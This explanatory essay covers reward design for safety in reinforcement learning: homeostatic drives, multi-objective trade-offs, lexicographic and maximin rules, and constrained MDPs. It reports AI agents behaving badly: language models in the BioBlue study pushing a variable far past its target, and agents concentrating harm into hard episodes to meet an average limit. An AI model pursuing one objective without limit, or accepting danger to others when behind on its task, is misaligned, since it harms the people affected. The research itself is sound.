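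The resulting agent tolerates more danger as it gets hungrier and less as its injuries worsen, without a separate rule for either. But the designer chose the shape of D, which determines how much risk of injury the agent accepts for food. Squaring produces sensible behaviour in this example, though it isn't guaranteed to reflect the actual relative value of getting food and avoiding injury.

If death simply ends the run, an agent rewarded for relieving its drives loses nothing by dying when all its needs are met. Metoyer proves that such an agent can never collect more relief than the drive it starts with. When that drive is zero, its future reward can total no more than zero, because it loses reward as its needs grow and eating can only restore what it lost. An animal's V(x), by contrast, is highest when the animal is well fed, which is the basis of asset protection. A designer who wants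 the same caution has to add a penalty for death or a reward for staying alive.

Metoyer tested whether a limit on reward makes an agent safer by leaving it little to gain from extreme behaviour. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also earned reward by relieving three needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. In some runs, they could take an action that reset all three needs to zero, as if a mouse could switch off its own AgRP neurons.

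The agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. An agent that abandoned the task could earn at most 0.75, while one that used the reset once or twice and then reached the goal could earn at least 1.46 in every layout Metoyer checked. The limit on the reward therefore worked as intended, because giving up the task was never the best policy. The agents failed to learn the better policy, and their choices stayed close to random. A penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset restored success in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 they succeeded in only 3 of 20. Even when a bounded reward leaves completing the task as the best policy, it can still keep an ordinary learning algorithm from finding that policy.

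### One learner or several?

An agent with several needs can add up the rewards and train one learner on the total, or it can give each need its own learner. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (Dulberg et al., 2023) compared the two. The agents had to find different resources in a simulated world and keep several internal variables near their set points. In the modular agent, each learner scored every possible move for its own need, and the agent made the move with the highest total score.

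The modular agents were better at keeping all their variables in balance. They also coped better when the world changed and when the number of needs increased. They explored without the random moves that designers usually add, because a need that had gone unmet for a while drove the agent somewhere new. Each learner had a simpler problem, since it could ignore whatever did not affect its own variable.

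Adding up separate scores has a known weakness, however, which matters most when the needs conflict. Each learner may score a move as if it will control every later move. Suppose a vole in cover can fetch a meal worth 10 to hunger at a cost of 8 to fear, or wait one step, and each step of delay reduces the meal's value by a tenth:

| | Hunger's score | Fear's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the meal now | 10 | −8 | 2 |
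| Wait in cover | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The hunger learner's score for waiting is 9, which assumes the vole will fetch the meal on the next step. The fear learner's score is 0, which assumes the vole will stay in cover for good. These assumptions can't both be right, but the total score favours waiting at every step, so the vole starves. A single learner with a summed reward would avoid this mistake because it would value the meal at 2 now and 1.8 a step later, so the vole would fetch it now.

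Growing hunger might eventually break the deadlock, and designers can also train each learner on the moves the whole agent actually makes. Dulberg and colleagues' results are a good reason to use separate learners for needs such as food and water, which an agent can satisfy in turn. They are weaker evidence about danger, because an agent can't recover from being killed. Their task was to keep resources in balance, and an agent that neglects one resource for a while can usually make up for it later.

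### Artificial foragers with something to fear

Some recent simulations include both energy and predators. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) uses ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid of which the agent sees only a small window. The agent has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators that appear near food and chase it. A single learner handles the combined reward, which at each step is 0.5 if health, food, drink and energy are all above half their maximum, and falls by 0.2 for each one that is below.

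This reward changes abruptly at a threshold, whereas the squared drive changes gradually. An agent with 40% of its maximum food loses the same 0.2 as an agent with 10%, so the reward does not make a meal more valuable to the hungrier agent. Any extra urgency has to come from the agent learning that starvation damages its health and can kill it.

The trained agents explored first and then went back to patches they remembered. They preferred patches where they had seen more food and avoided those where they had met more predators. They also tended to sleep in corners, where predators reached them less often. The analysis of patch choice used the history of each patch but left out the agent's hunger, so it can't show whether a starving agent would return to a patch that a well-fed one avoids.

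Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, simulated prey whose rewards evolved. The prey inherited four fixed reward weights, for eating, moving, seeing other prey and seeing predators. They inherited no behaviour and had to learn it from those rewards during their lives. Prey died if they ran out of energy or a predator ate them, and those with more energy were more likely to reproduce.

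In three of five runs, prey mostly evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, which works like fear. In the other two, most prey found predators rewarding to see, but they also evolved a strong attraction to other prey, which suggests that safety in groups had replaced individual avoidance. Both kinds of prey could coexist in one population. Prey evolved stronger fear when predators had wider mouths and could catch them more easily.

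Kanagawa and Doya then replaced the predators with pits that drained 10 units of energy from any agent that fell in, a serious loss when prey normally keep 10 to 20. No fear of the pits evolved. One possible reason is that an agent can learn from falling into a pit but not from being eaten, so it needs an inborn fear only of predators. But the pits neither moved nor killed directly, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences.

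The weights stayed the same throughout an agent's life, so hunger could not reduce fear as it does through AgRP neurons. The agents could observe their own energy and could have learned to behave differently when it was low, but seeing a predator carried the same penalty whether the prey was full or starving.

An agent can observe a variable without acting on it. Hayes (2026), in *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, trained agents to collect three items of food on a small grid with three threats. *Allostasis* means preparing for a need before it arises. Hayes tested whether a simple statistical probe could detect low energy from an agent's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.93, even after Hayes removed the variables that recorded energy directly.

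Yet when Hayes gave the agents a neutral energy reading, it changed what the probe could predict more than what the agents did. The agents carried plenty of information about their energy, but their behaviour depended much more on other things, such as sensing when they had reached food. Runs lasted at most 40 steps, so the agents may have had little reason to adjust to low energy. Finding a "low energy" signal inside an agent doesn't show that the signal controls how much danger the agent accepts.

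*Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* (Szczecina, 2026) uses a simpler model, in which agents follow fixed rules and sometimes mistake predators for food. Agents that trusted their first impression survived for about 650 of 750 steps when 20% of labels were wrong, but for only 200 when half were. Agents that stopped to look again lived longest, and predators killed far fewer of them, but more of them starved. Their rule for when to check did not depend on their energy, so an agent about to starve stopped to look as readily as a full one. The foraging models suggest improving this rule by making the amount of checking depend on energy reserves.

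### Can a language model stop at enough?

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models would follow a homeostatic objective, described in their instructions, over many steps. The study used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and ran each task ten times for 100 steps. At every step, the model saw the current values and its reward, and replied with how much to consume or harvest.

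| Task | What happened |
|---|---|
| Harvest a crop that regrows faster when more is left | GPT-4o mini harvested too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| Keep one variable near a target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Keep two independent variables near their targets | Both models sometimes drove one variable far above its target |
| Divide ten units a step between two totals, with diminishing returns | Both models often put everything into one total |

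The failures in the third task were extreme. In one run, GPT-4o mini had both variables within 4 units of their target of 100 at step 41, but it kept feeding one of them, which was 232 above its target by step 96. In another run, it consumed increasing amounts, reaching 325 units in a single step, and the variable rose to nearly 11,000 above its target. The correct action in both cases was to consume nothing and wait.

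Pihlakas and Kuriakose published examples and full logs but no failure rates. In an accompanying post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta argue that averages would hide the pattern, because each run goes wrong at a different step and either variable may run away. That is a good reason to publish the logs, but a count of failed runs would not have hidden the pattern. They add that some runs succeeded to the end, and that models that went wrong usually did not recover.

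The models seem to have understood the task. They handled a single target well, and in one run GPT-4o mini waited while a variable fell from 48 to 31 above its target before adding 5 units a step again. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The models may copy their own recent replies, so that a few large numbers lead to more. They may fall back on maximising when uncertain. Or their training may have added up separate goals in a way that rewards pursuing one and neglecting the rest.

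The logs fit all three explanations. Even the run with ever larger amounts could be imitation, if the model was continuing a pattern of adding five each time. Removing the message history could test this. The models did not strictly need the history, because each prompt included the current values. If the runaway behaviour stopped, imitation would be the likely cause.

Scarcity is not a plausible cause of these failures, because the resource in the two-target task was unlimited and the model faced no threat if it fell short. The results are therefore a reason for caution about relying on written targets to keep an agent's behaviour within bounds, but they don't address whether failing agents take more risks. Both models date from 2024, so we can't infer how often current models would fail in the same way.

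## What happens when safety is a weighted term in the reward?

The simplest way to make an artificial agent avoid harming others is to subtract a penalty for each harm from its task reward. The agent then maximises a single number, and the size of the penalty, or *weight*, determines how much task reward it will give up to avoid a harm. The simulated agents that relieved hunger and avoided injury traded the two off differently as their condition changed, whereas a designer usually fixes the weight in advance.

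### A fixed price for harm

An artificial agent can face the same problem as the forager with four rounds, except that the danger falls on someone else. To pass, the agent must complete a certain number of units of work. A safe method completes 1 unit a round and a fast method completes 2, but each use of the fast method has a 10% chance of harming another person. A harm does not stop the agent or undo its work. The reward is 1 for passing or 0 for failing, minus w for each harm.

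As for the forager, each unit beyond 4 requires one more fast round, which now costs 0.1 × w on average. With w = 4, that is 0.4 a round:

| Units needed | Fast rounds needed | Value of passing | Value of giving up | Value of giving up if failing costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | 3 | −0.2 | 0 | −1 |
| 8 | 4 | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

With no penalty for failing, the agent should use the fast method if it needs 5 or 6 units and give up if it needs 7 or 8, so it takes risks when it is slightly behind but not when it is far behind. The forager did best by accepting danger in all four cases, because failing would kill it.

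Now suppose the designer deducts 1 for failing, to make the agent try harder. Giving up is then worse than passing in all four rows, so the agent always accepts the danger. Only the gap between passing and failing affects the choice, and the new penalty doubles that gap. The designer would have to double w to 8 to get the old behaviour back.

The agent's choice depends on how far behind it is only because the task has a pass mark. If the designer instead gave a reward of 0.3 for each unit of work, a fast round would add 0.3 to the agent's reward and subtract 0.4 for expected harm, so the agent would never use the fast method. At 0.5 per unit, it would use the fast method in every round, however much work it had already done.

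A weighted sum can still be right in principle. If a harm is four times as bad as passing is good, the agent that gives up at 7 units is choosing correctly. But a designer may add a failure penalty just to speed up learning, without noticing that it lowers the relative weight of harm to other people.

A cap on the penalty causes a different problem. Suppose the agent loses 4 the first time it harms someone and nothing after that, as it would if a safety test marked each run as harmful or harmless. An agent that needs 6 units still begins, because its chance of causing at least one harm in two fast rounds is 19%, so its expected reward is 1 − 4 × 0.19 = 0.24. If its first fast round hurts somebody, later harms add no penalty. It then needs only one more fast round, but it loses nothing by using the fast method in all three that remain, and even a tiny bonus for speed would make that its best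 policy. If each harm had a separate penalty, the agent would still have a reason to be careful after the first one.

### Policies that no weight selects

In *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, the agent receives a vector of rewards at each step, a list with one number for each objective, such as task progress and safety. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *utility function* for the rule that combines each objective's total reward into a single score. Applying such a rule is called *scalarisation*, and it is *linear* when the rule is a weighted sum.

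Without a utility function, many policies can't be ranked, because one is better for the task and another is safer. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy beats on one objective without losing on another. Here are three invented policies for the hospital's agent, scored out of 10:

| Policy | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite all the records at once | 10 | 0 |
| Check every record | 0 | 10 |
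| Check a sample from each batch | 4 | 4 |

All three are on the Pareto front. With equal weights of 0.5, overwriting and checking everything each score 5, and sampling scores 4. Giving speed more weight raises the score for overwriting, and giving safety more weight raises the score for checking everything, so one of the two always scores at least 5. Sampling scores 4 whatever the weights are, so a designer who prefers it can't get it by adjusting them. Changing the weights can only switch the agent between overwriting and checking everything.

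On a graph of speed against safety, sampling lies on a concave part of the front, below the straight line between the two extremes. No linear weighting can select a policy there.

Even when a suitable weight exists, it may be hard to find. Hayes and colleagues describe the usual procedure as semi-blind. An engineer guesses some weights, trains the agent, looks at what it does and tries again. The engineer stops at the first acceptable policy, which may be far from the best. Hayes and colleagues also object that engineers end up making trade-offs that the people affected should make, such as how much risk of flooding to accept for more hydroelectric power. If the agent learned a range of policies instead, those people could see the options before choosing.

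Separate scores also make mistakes easier to diagnose. If a robot with a single score breaks a vase, it can report only that swerving would have lowered that score by 3.451. With separate scores, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5%. Its owner could then tell whether the robot had misjudged the danger to the dog or given that danger too much weight.

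### The average night and every night

One way around the dent in the front is to choose between policies at random. If the hospital's agent tosses a coin each night to decide whether to overwrite everything or check everything, it averages 5 for speed and 5 for safety, which beats sampling on both. More generally, mixtures of the policies that linear weights select can match the average results of any policy on the front.

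The hospital would be unwise to accept the coin toss, since the agent would endanger its records on half of all nights. Suppose the hospital judges the agent by the worse of its two scores. If it averages each score across nights and then takes the lower average, the coin toss gets 5 and sampling gets 4. If it takes the lower score on each night instead, the coin toss always gets 0, because one of its two scores is 0 each night, and sampling still gets 4.

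The first calculation, which researchers call the *scalarised expected return*, averages the totals and then applies the utility function. The second, the *expected scalarised return*, applies the utility function to each run and then averages the results. The order makes no difference with a weighted sum, but it can change which policy is best when the utility function is nonlinear. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. She can plan for the average if her employer lets early days make up for late ones, but she needs a plan that works every day if her employer fines her for each late arrival. Serious harm is usually more like the second case, because the agent's care on other nights doesn't help a patient whose records are lost.

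Some harms depend on exposure over several timescales at once. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) consider three workers who share three tasks involving a toxic substance. A worker's average daily dose is the toxicity of the task times one minus the worker's skill. On the worst task, with a toxicity of 70, the most skilled worker gets 17.5 units a day and the next gets 28. In the model, harm rises most steeply around 25 units in a day and around 400 in a month. Always giving the worst task to the most skilled worker keeps each daily dose below 25, but that worker's doses add up to 525 over a 30-day month. Sharing the task spreads the monthly dose but exposes someone else to 28 units in a day.

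Mertens and colleagues argue that existing methods each apply the utility function at only one timescale, whereas a responsible employer has to consider every timescale. So does an artificial agent that can do harm both in one large accident and through many small ones.

### Why the agent needs a record of past rewards

A nonlinear utility function also changes the information the agent needs. With a capped penalty, for example, the best action depends on whether the agent has already harmed someone. Two agents with the same work and time left should act differently if only one has reached the cap.

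Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, use a task with two steps and two objectives to show that an agent can need to remember past rewards to choose well. The first step gives 4 points to one objective at random. In the second, the agent chooses which objective gets another 4. Its utility is the lower of the two totals. An agent that remembers the first reward gives the second to the other objective and always scores 4. An agent that sees only its present position has to guess, so it scores 0 half the time and averages 2.

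The remedy is *state augmentation*, which here means adding the rewards received so far to what the agent observes. Standard reinforcement learning works without this because it splits the total into past and future rewards, and nothing the agent does now can change the past. With a weighted sum, the past adds the same amount to every option. With a nonlinear utility, it can change which option is best. (Homeostatic objectives have the same feature, since the value of more food depends on how much the agent has already had.)

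Vamplew and Foale point out that the agent must keep receiving rewards after deployment, even if it has stopped learning, a practical consequence that earlier work had overlooked. During training, engineers may measure rewards with motion-capture cameras or read them from a simulator, but neither may be available once a robot is at work. The hospital's agent might have the same problem if testers checked for damaged records during training but nobody did afterwards.

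A learned model that predicts the missing rewards is only a partial substitute. In the two-step task it would predict the average first reward, 2 points for each objective, so the agent couldn't tell which reward it had actually received. Vamplew and Foale therefore add a safer first move that always ends with 3 points for each objective. An agent should take this move if it must rely on predictions, but ignore it and score 4 if it can see its rewards. Vamplew and Foale recommend training with the predicted rewards from the start if the real ones will be missing later.

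### Putting one objective first

A *lexicographic* order ranks objectives as a dictionary ranks words, by the first letter and then, only if that is the same, by the second. An agent with this kind of preference compares policies on its most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. Exact ties are rare, so Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version with thresholds:

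1. Rank the objectives and set a threshold for each one except the last.
2. Reduce any score above its threshold to the threshold, so that exceeding it brings no further benefit.
3. Compare the policies on the first objective.
4. If they tie, move to the next objective, and so on to the last, which has no threshold.

Suppose the four-round agent ranks passing first and safety second, so that safety only breaks ties between policies that are equally likely to pass. If it needs 5 to 8 units, it uses the fast method as often as it must to pass, even if each fast round has a 90% chance of hurting someone. If it needs 9 units, no policy can pass, so they all tie and the agent chooses the safest one. The desperate forager likewise accepted whatever danger it took to reach the threshold.

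If safety comes first and the agent is required to cause no harm at all, it never uses the fast method. It would fail the task to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of harm. In most real work every action carries some risk, so such an agent would put all its effort into reducing risk and might do nothing. A designer can instead set the safety threshold at, say, 0.2 expected harms per run, which permits two fast rounds and makes the safety-first order work like a limit on harm.

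A less demanding task threshold doesn't reliably prevent desperation either. Suppose the agent needs 5 units in four rounds, and the safe method completes 2 units instead of 1 on a quarter of rounds. If the agent stays safe throughout, it passes 68% of the time, so a designer who requires a 65% chance of passing might expect it to stay safe. But *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a method that applies the threshold afresh in every state. After three unlucky rounds, the agent needs 2 units in the last round. The safe method gives it only a 25% chance, which is below the threshold, so it uses the fast method. To avoid this, the designer would have to apply the threshold to the policy as a whole.

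The standard learning algorithm for thresholded orders has another weakness, which Tercan and Prabhu found in a maze where the first objective was to reach a goal and the second was to avoid bad tiles. With discounting, the goal is worth slightly less with each step of distance. If the threshold equals the goal's full value, only the last move meets it, so everywhere else the agent ignores the bad tiles to arrive sooner. Without discounting, every move that leaves the goal within reach meets the threshold, so the agent has no reason ever to arrive. Tercan and Prabhu's own method changes the policy only in directions that should not make the more important objective worse. On this kind of problem, it found a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time in 4 of 10 training runs, and in 7 of 10 when avoiding bad tiles came first. This improves on the standard algorithm, which fails completely,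 but it is not yet reliable.

### Protecting the lowest score

The *maximin* rule judges a policy by its lowest score, as the hospital did, so a high score on one objective can't make up for a very low one on another. It also ignores every improvement except in the lowest score. *Soft maximin* is a compromise between this rule and a plain average. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives one way to build soft versions of such rules. With two objectives that score J₁ and J₂, the soft minimum is

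(J₁·e^(−αJ₁) + J₂·e^(−αJ₂)) / (e^(−αJ₁) + e^(−αJ₂)).

This is a weighted average in which a lower score gets a larger weight, and α sets how much larger. Compare a reckless policy that scores 9 for the task and 1 for safety with a balanced policy that scores 5 and 4:

| | Reckless policy | Balanced policy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average (α = 0) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| α = 0.1 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| α = 1 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
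| Maximin | 1 | 4 |

The average favours the reckless policy, but even a mild preference for the lower score reverses the choice.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, started from loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. One of their functions uses an exponential curve for losses and a logarithmic one for gains. On curves of this kind, a gain of 3 might add ln(1 + 3), or about 1.4, while a loss of 3 would subtract e³ − 1, or about 19. Offsetting that loss would then take a gain of nearly 200 million on another objective. The function learned faster than an earlier thresholded method on three of four test tasks.

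These rules protect whichever objective is doing worst, and that may be the task. Suppose a shortcut adds 2 to the task score and takes 3 from safety. Under maximin, an agent with 9 for the task and 8 for safety should refuse the shortcut, because its lowest score would fall from 8 to 5. An agent with 2 for the task and 8 for safety should accept it, because its lowest score would rise from 2 to 4. The agent that is failing at its task accepts danger that the successful one refuses, much as a hungry animal does. Designers who want to prevent this would have to treat safety differently from the task, for example by applying loss aversion only to safety.

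### Is one number enough?

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward Is Enough* that maximising a scalar reward, a single number, could account for intelligence and all its abilities. They held that this number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward would also cover special cases such as multi-objective learning. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that Sutton told them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

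Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is a special case of a vector reward, with one entry. Linear weights miss the concave parts of the Pareto front, and no single number can represent some preferences, including lexicographic ones. An agent trained on one total also has to relearn its policy when people's priorities change, whereas an agent with separate rewards can learn policies for many priorities in advance. They add that maximising one simple reward without limit is dangerous. *Reward Is Enough* describes an agent that gets a point for each round pebble it collects and might learn to use tools, persuade people and found a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which an AI uses up the world's resources to make paperclips.

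Their argument from biology is weaker. They point out that food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one, so the "exchange rate" between drives changes with context, and they take this as evidence against a single objective. But the foraging models use a single number, V(x), and the exchange rate in those models, V'(x)/V(x), also changes with the animal's reserves. A changing exchange rate therefore shows only that the calculation has to include the animal's state. The brain may still use separate systems for hunger and fear, but that wouldn't rule out describing the best behaviour with one number.

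The best answer from the scalar side is more precise than the original claim. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, prove that a scalar reward can represent a goal exactly when the preferences behind it satisfy five conditions, or *axioms*. Their result assumes that these preferences concern what happens to the agent or its designer, rather than the policy itself. In plain words, the axioms are:

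- **Completeness**: any two prospects are comparable, even if the verdict is indifference.
- **Transitivity**: preferences don't run in circles.
- **Independence**: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a 50% chance of the apple to a 50% chance of the banana, if the other 50% brings the same thing in both cases.
- **Continuity**: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
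- **Temporal indifference**: an event that has just happened may weaken all preferences between futures by the same proportion, or leave them unchanged, but can't strengthen or reverse them.

A strict safety-first order violates continuity. The four-round agent can pass without harm (A), fail without harm (B) or pass with harm (C). It prefers A to B and B to C, so continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. No such gamble exists, because any chance of C, however small, makes the gamble worse than B, and with no chance of C the gamble is just A, which is better than B.

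The capped penalty breaks temporal indifference. Before any harm occurs, a future with one harm is worse than a future with none. Once the penalty reaches its cap, the two futures are equally good if the agent does the same work in both, but passing is still better than failing by as much as before. Bowling and colleagues explain how adding information to the state can repair a similar failure, which arises when a goal penalises variance. Here, adding a record of past harm to the state would repair the failure.

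Defenders of scalar reward can reply that few people hold preferences that break continuity. Someone who drives to the cinema, for example, accepts a small chance of killing a pedestrian for an evening's entertainment. In the four-round task, weights can reproduce both lexicographic orders. With no penalty for failing, any positive w below 2.5 makes the agent pass whenever it can, and any w above 10 makes it refuse all danger. The theoretical limit matters less when an agent has only a few distinct outcomes to compare.

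Much of the remaining disagreement is about who combines the objectives, and when. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept that a multi-objective agent also ends up comparing single numbers, but it does so after learning about each objective separately, whereas a conventional agent receives the combined number. If the rule for combining objectives is nonlinear, a conventional agent may have to wait until the end of a run for any reward, which slows its learning. Designers also often add small rewards for progress to speed up learning. Under suitable conditions these leave the best policy unchanged, but *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a nonlinear utility function can remove that guarantee.

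Vamplew and colleagues are right that a simple weighted sum can't express everything a designer might want, but they have not shown that one number is insufficient when the agent's state includes what it needs and the preferences satisfy the axioms. The practical case for separate scores is stronger, because people can inspect them and change the trade-off without starting again.

### Helpfulness and safety in language models

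A language model is dangerous if it complies with every request and useless if it refuses every request. Some recent work still combines safety and usefulness with fixed weights. In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) used an AI coding agent to improve *harnesses*, the programs that write a language model's prompts, route its calls and process its answers. The system ranked each harness by accuracy plus safety, minus a small penalty for length. One percentage point of safety counted as much as one percentage point of accuracy or a reduction of 1,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

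Half of the safety score came from refusing unsafe requests and half from helping with harmless ones, so a harness that refused everything would score 0.5, as would one that complied with everything. An earlier system that searched only for accuracy scored 0.569, not much better than either. The combined search scored higher than the earlier system on both safety, at 0.781, and accuracy on other tasks, at 0.539 against 0.478.

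The ranking used a weighted sum of the scores, but the coding agent also saw each score separately, along with a record of each attempt. When Mukherjee and Tanjim replaced the detailed records with plain scores, safety fell from 0.781 to 0.754. This is consistent with the case for more informative feedback, but with 50 test examples in each of the three safety categories, the difference is only about four answers. The gap of 0.212 from the accuracy-only system is much harder to attribute to chance.

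Other researchers set thresholds instead. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, trains language models to maximise one objective while keeping the others above adjustable minimum levels. He applies the method to models with billions of parameters, on tasks that include balancing helpfulness against harmlessness. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a much smaller model, with 70 million parameters, to be helpful within a limit on safety costs. The combined training objective stabilised, which is evidence that the algorithm works but little evidence of how safe the model's answers were.

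*Evolution Under Fire* (2026) searches for harnesses that resist attack. It scores usefulness and security risk separately, then minimises risk among the harnesses that meet a required level of usefulness, which reverses the usual arrangement. The requirement stops the search from making a system "safe" by disabling it, but it also puts the task first, as the desperate four-round agent did. If no harness can be both useful enough and secure, the search will select a useful one with a serious weakness over a secure one that isn't useful enough, so somebody has to check the remaining risk before using it.

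## Does a safety constraint work better than a weight?

A designer who gives harm a weight has to decide how much task reward one harm is worth. Deciding how much harm to accept, such as one damaged record in a million, is often easier. A *constrained MDP* (Markov decision process) uses this kind of limit. It measures harm with a cost signal separate from the reward, and the agent has to maximise its expected reward while keeping its expected total cost under the limit. In the standard version, the limit applies to the average over many *episodes*, or complete runs of the task.

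### Turning a limit into a price

Most learning algorithms maximise a single number, so they have to turn the limit back into a penalty. The usual technique is the *Lagrangian method*. The agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, where λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price for breaking the constraint. The algorithm finds the price by trial:

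1. Start with a low price, often zero.
2. Improve the policy's score for reward − λ × cost.
3. Measure the average cost. If it is above the limit, raise λ in proportion to the excess. If it is below, lower λ, but never below zero.
4. Go back to step 2.

Under a constraint, the agent still maximises a weighted sum, but the learning algorithm sets the weight, λ. This helps when a designer changes the reward. In the four-round task, adding a penalty of 1 for failing made the agent accept danger it had previously refused. With a constraint, that extra danger would push average harm over the limit, the algorithm would raise λ until it had doubled, and the agent would return to its old behaviour. With a fixed weight, the designer would have to double it themselves.

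### One price for every state

An animal should choose the option with the largest V'(x)·g − μ·V(x). An agent trained with the Lagrangian method should choose the option with the largest V'(x)·g − λ·c, where x is its progress, g is its rate of progress and c is the rate at which it harms others. The agent should therefore accept at most V'(x)/λ of extra harm for one more unit of progress. The corresponding limit for the animal is V'(x)/V(x).

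The agent can still respond to its progress, because V'(x) is large just short of the pass mark and zero beyond it. But λ is the same in every state, while the weight an animal gives to danger, V(x), rises as its prospects improve.

An animal can use a constant exchange rate too, under the baseline conditions of the Risk-spreading Theorem in *General Results concerning the Trade-Off between Gaining Energy and Avoiding Predation*. An artificial agent in similar conditions might copy records at a predictable speed and make no more errors late at night than earlier. A single λ would lead it to work at a steady pace, as it should.

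Outside those conditions, an animal's exchange rate has to change, partly because the future it would lose by dying is worth more in some states than in others. A given harm to other people is equally bad whatever the agent's state. A patient loses as much if the agent destroys their records at seven as at two, however well the transfer is going. A constant λ is therefore right in more cases for artificial agents than for animals, provided that only the total amount of harm matters. The cost signal can count worse harms more heavily. But a constant λ can't guarantee that harm stays below a limit in each episode.

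### An acceptable average with dangerous episodes

Suppose the four-round agent gets tasks of different sizes. Half of its episodes need 4 units of work, a quarter need 5 and a quarter need 8. The agent still earns 1 for passing. Each fast round still has a 10% chance of harming someone, and harm doesn't end the episode. The designer limits average harm to 0.075 events per episode.

If the agent passed every episode, it would cause 0.1 expected harms in each 5-unit episode and 0.4 in each 8-unit one, for an average of 0.125. To stay within the limit, it should pass the 5-unit episodes first, because each of those passes causes less harm. Passing all of them adds 0.025 to the average. The remaining 0.05 lets it pass half of the 8-unit episodes.

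This policy corresponds to a weight of λ = 2.5. At that weight, passing a 5-unit episode is worth 1 − 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.75, and passing an 8-unit episode is worth 1 − 2.5 × 0.4 = 0, the same as giving up.

When the agent takes the danger in an 8-unit episode, it causes an expected 0.4 harms, over five times the average limit, and has a 34% chance of harming somebody. These are also the episodes in which the agent is furthest behind.

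The designer could instead give every episode a separate allowance of 0.1, and charge 0.1 for each fast round whether or not it hurts anyone. The agent could then use one fast round per episode, which is enough to complete 5 units but not 8:

| | No limit | Average limit of 0.075 | Allowance of 0.1 in each episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-unit episodes passed | All | All | All |
| 8-unit episodes passed | All | Half | None |
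| Overall pass rate | 100% | 87.5% | 75% |
| Average harm per episode | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| Most expected harm in any episode | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Over a hundred episodes, the average limit produces 12.5 more passes and 5 more harms than the separate allowance. One reason to prefer the average limit is that it controls total harm, and being harmed in an 8-unit episode is no worse than being harmed in a 5-unit one. But people affected by a hard episode gain nothing from the agent's caution in easy ones, and the danger they face depends on how common easy episodes are. If half of the 8-unit tasks became 4-unit tasks, the agent could accept the danger in all the remaining 8-unit episodes and still average 0.075.

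Trained agents do concentrate danger in this way. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum while limiting an average safety cost. With two standard methods, the agents met the limit by putting the task first from some starting positions and safety first from others. In some runs, they behaved much like an agent with no limit.

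A low average cost can also hide how often an agent breaks its limit, and by how much. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents that adapt to new tasks from their history, without further training. They adjusted λ after each episode according to whether the agent had gone over its budget. In a task where a simulated four-legged robot had to run within a hidden speed limit, this reduced the share of episodes over budget from 21% to 18%. But those episodes went over by about 12 units on average, compared with about 7 when λ stayed at zero. With a different simulated robot, the new method had a lower average cost than an earlier one, but the agent went over budget in 16% of episodes instead of 12%. Kwon and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both the frequency and the size of violations.

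### A task that no price can solve

At λ = 2.5, the four-round agent gets the same score whether it passes all, none or half of the 8-unit episodes. The weight is correct, but it doesn't determine which of these policies the agent should follow.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple task in which this ambiguity is complete. An agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it can go to either site, and from a site it can return to the base or stay. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The best policy is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at every step, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each place.

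Now replace the two requirements with weights. Each step at the base earns 1, and each step at the two sites earns λ₁ or λ₂:

- If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base at every opportunity. It spends half its time there, so at least one site gets too little.
- If either weight is above 1, the agent goes to the site with the higher weight and stays there for good.
- If both weights are exactly 1, every step earns the same and every policy ties.

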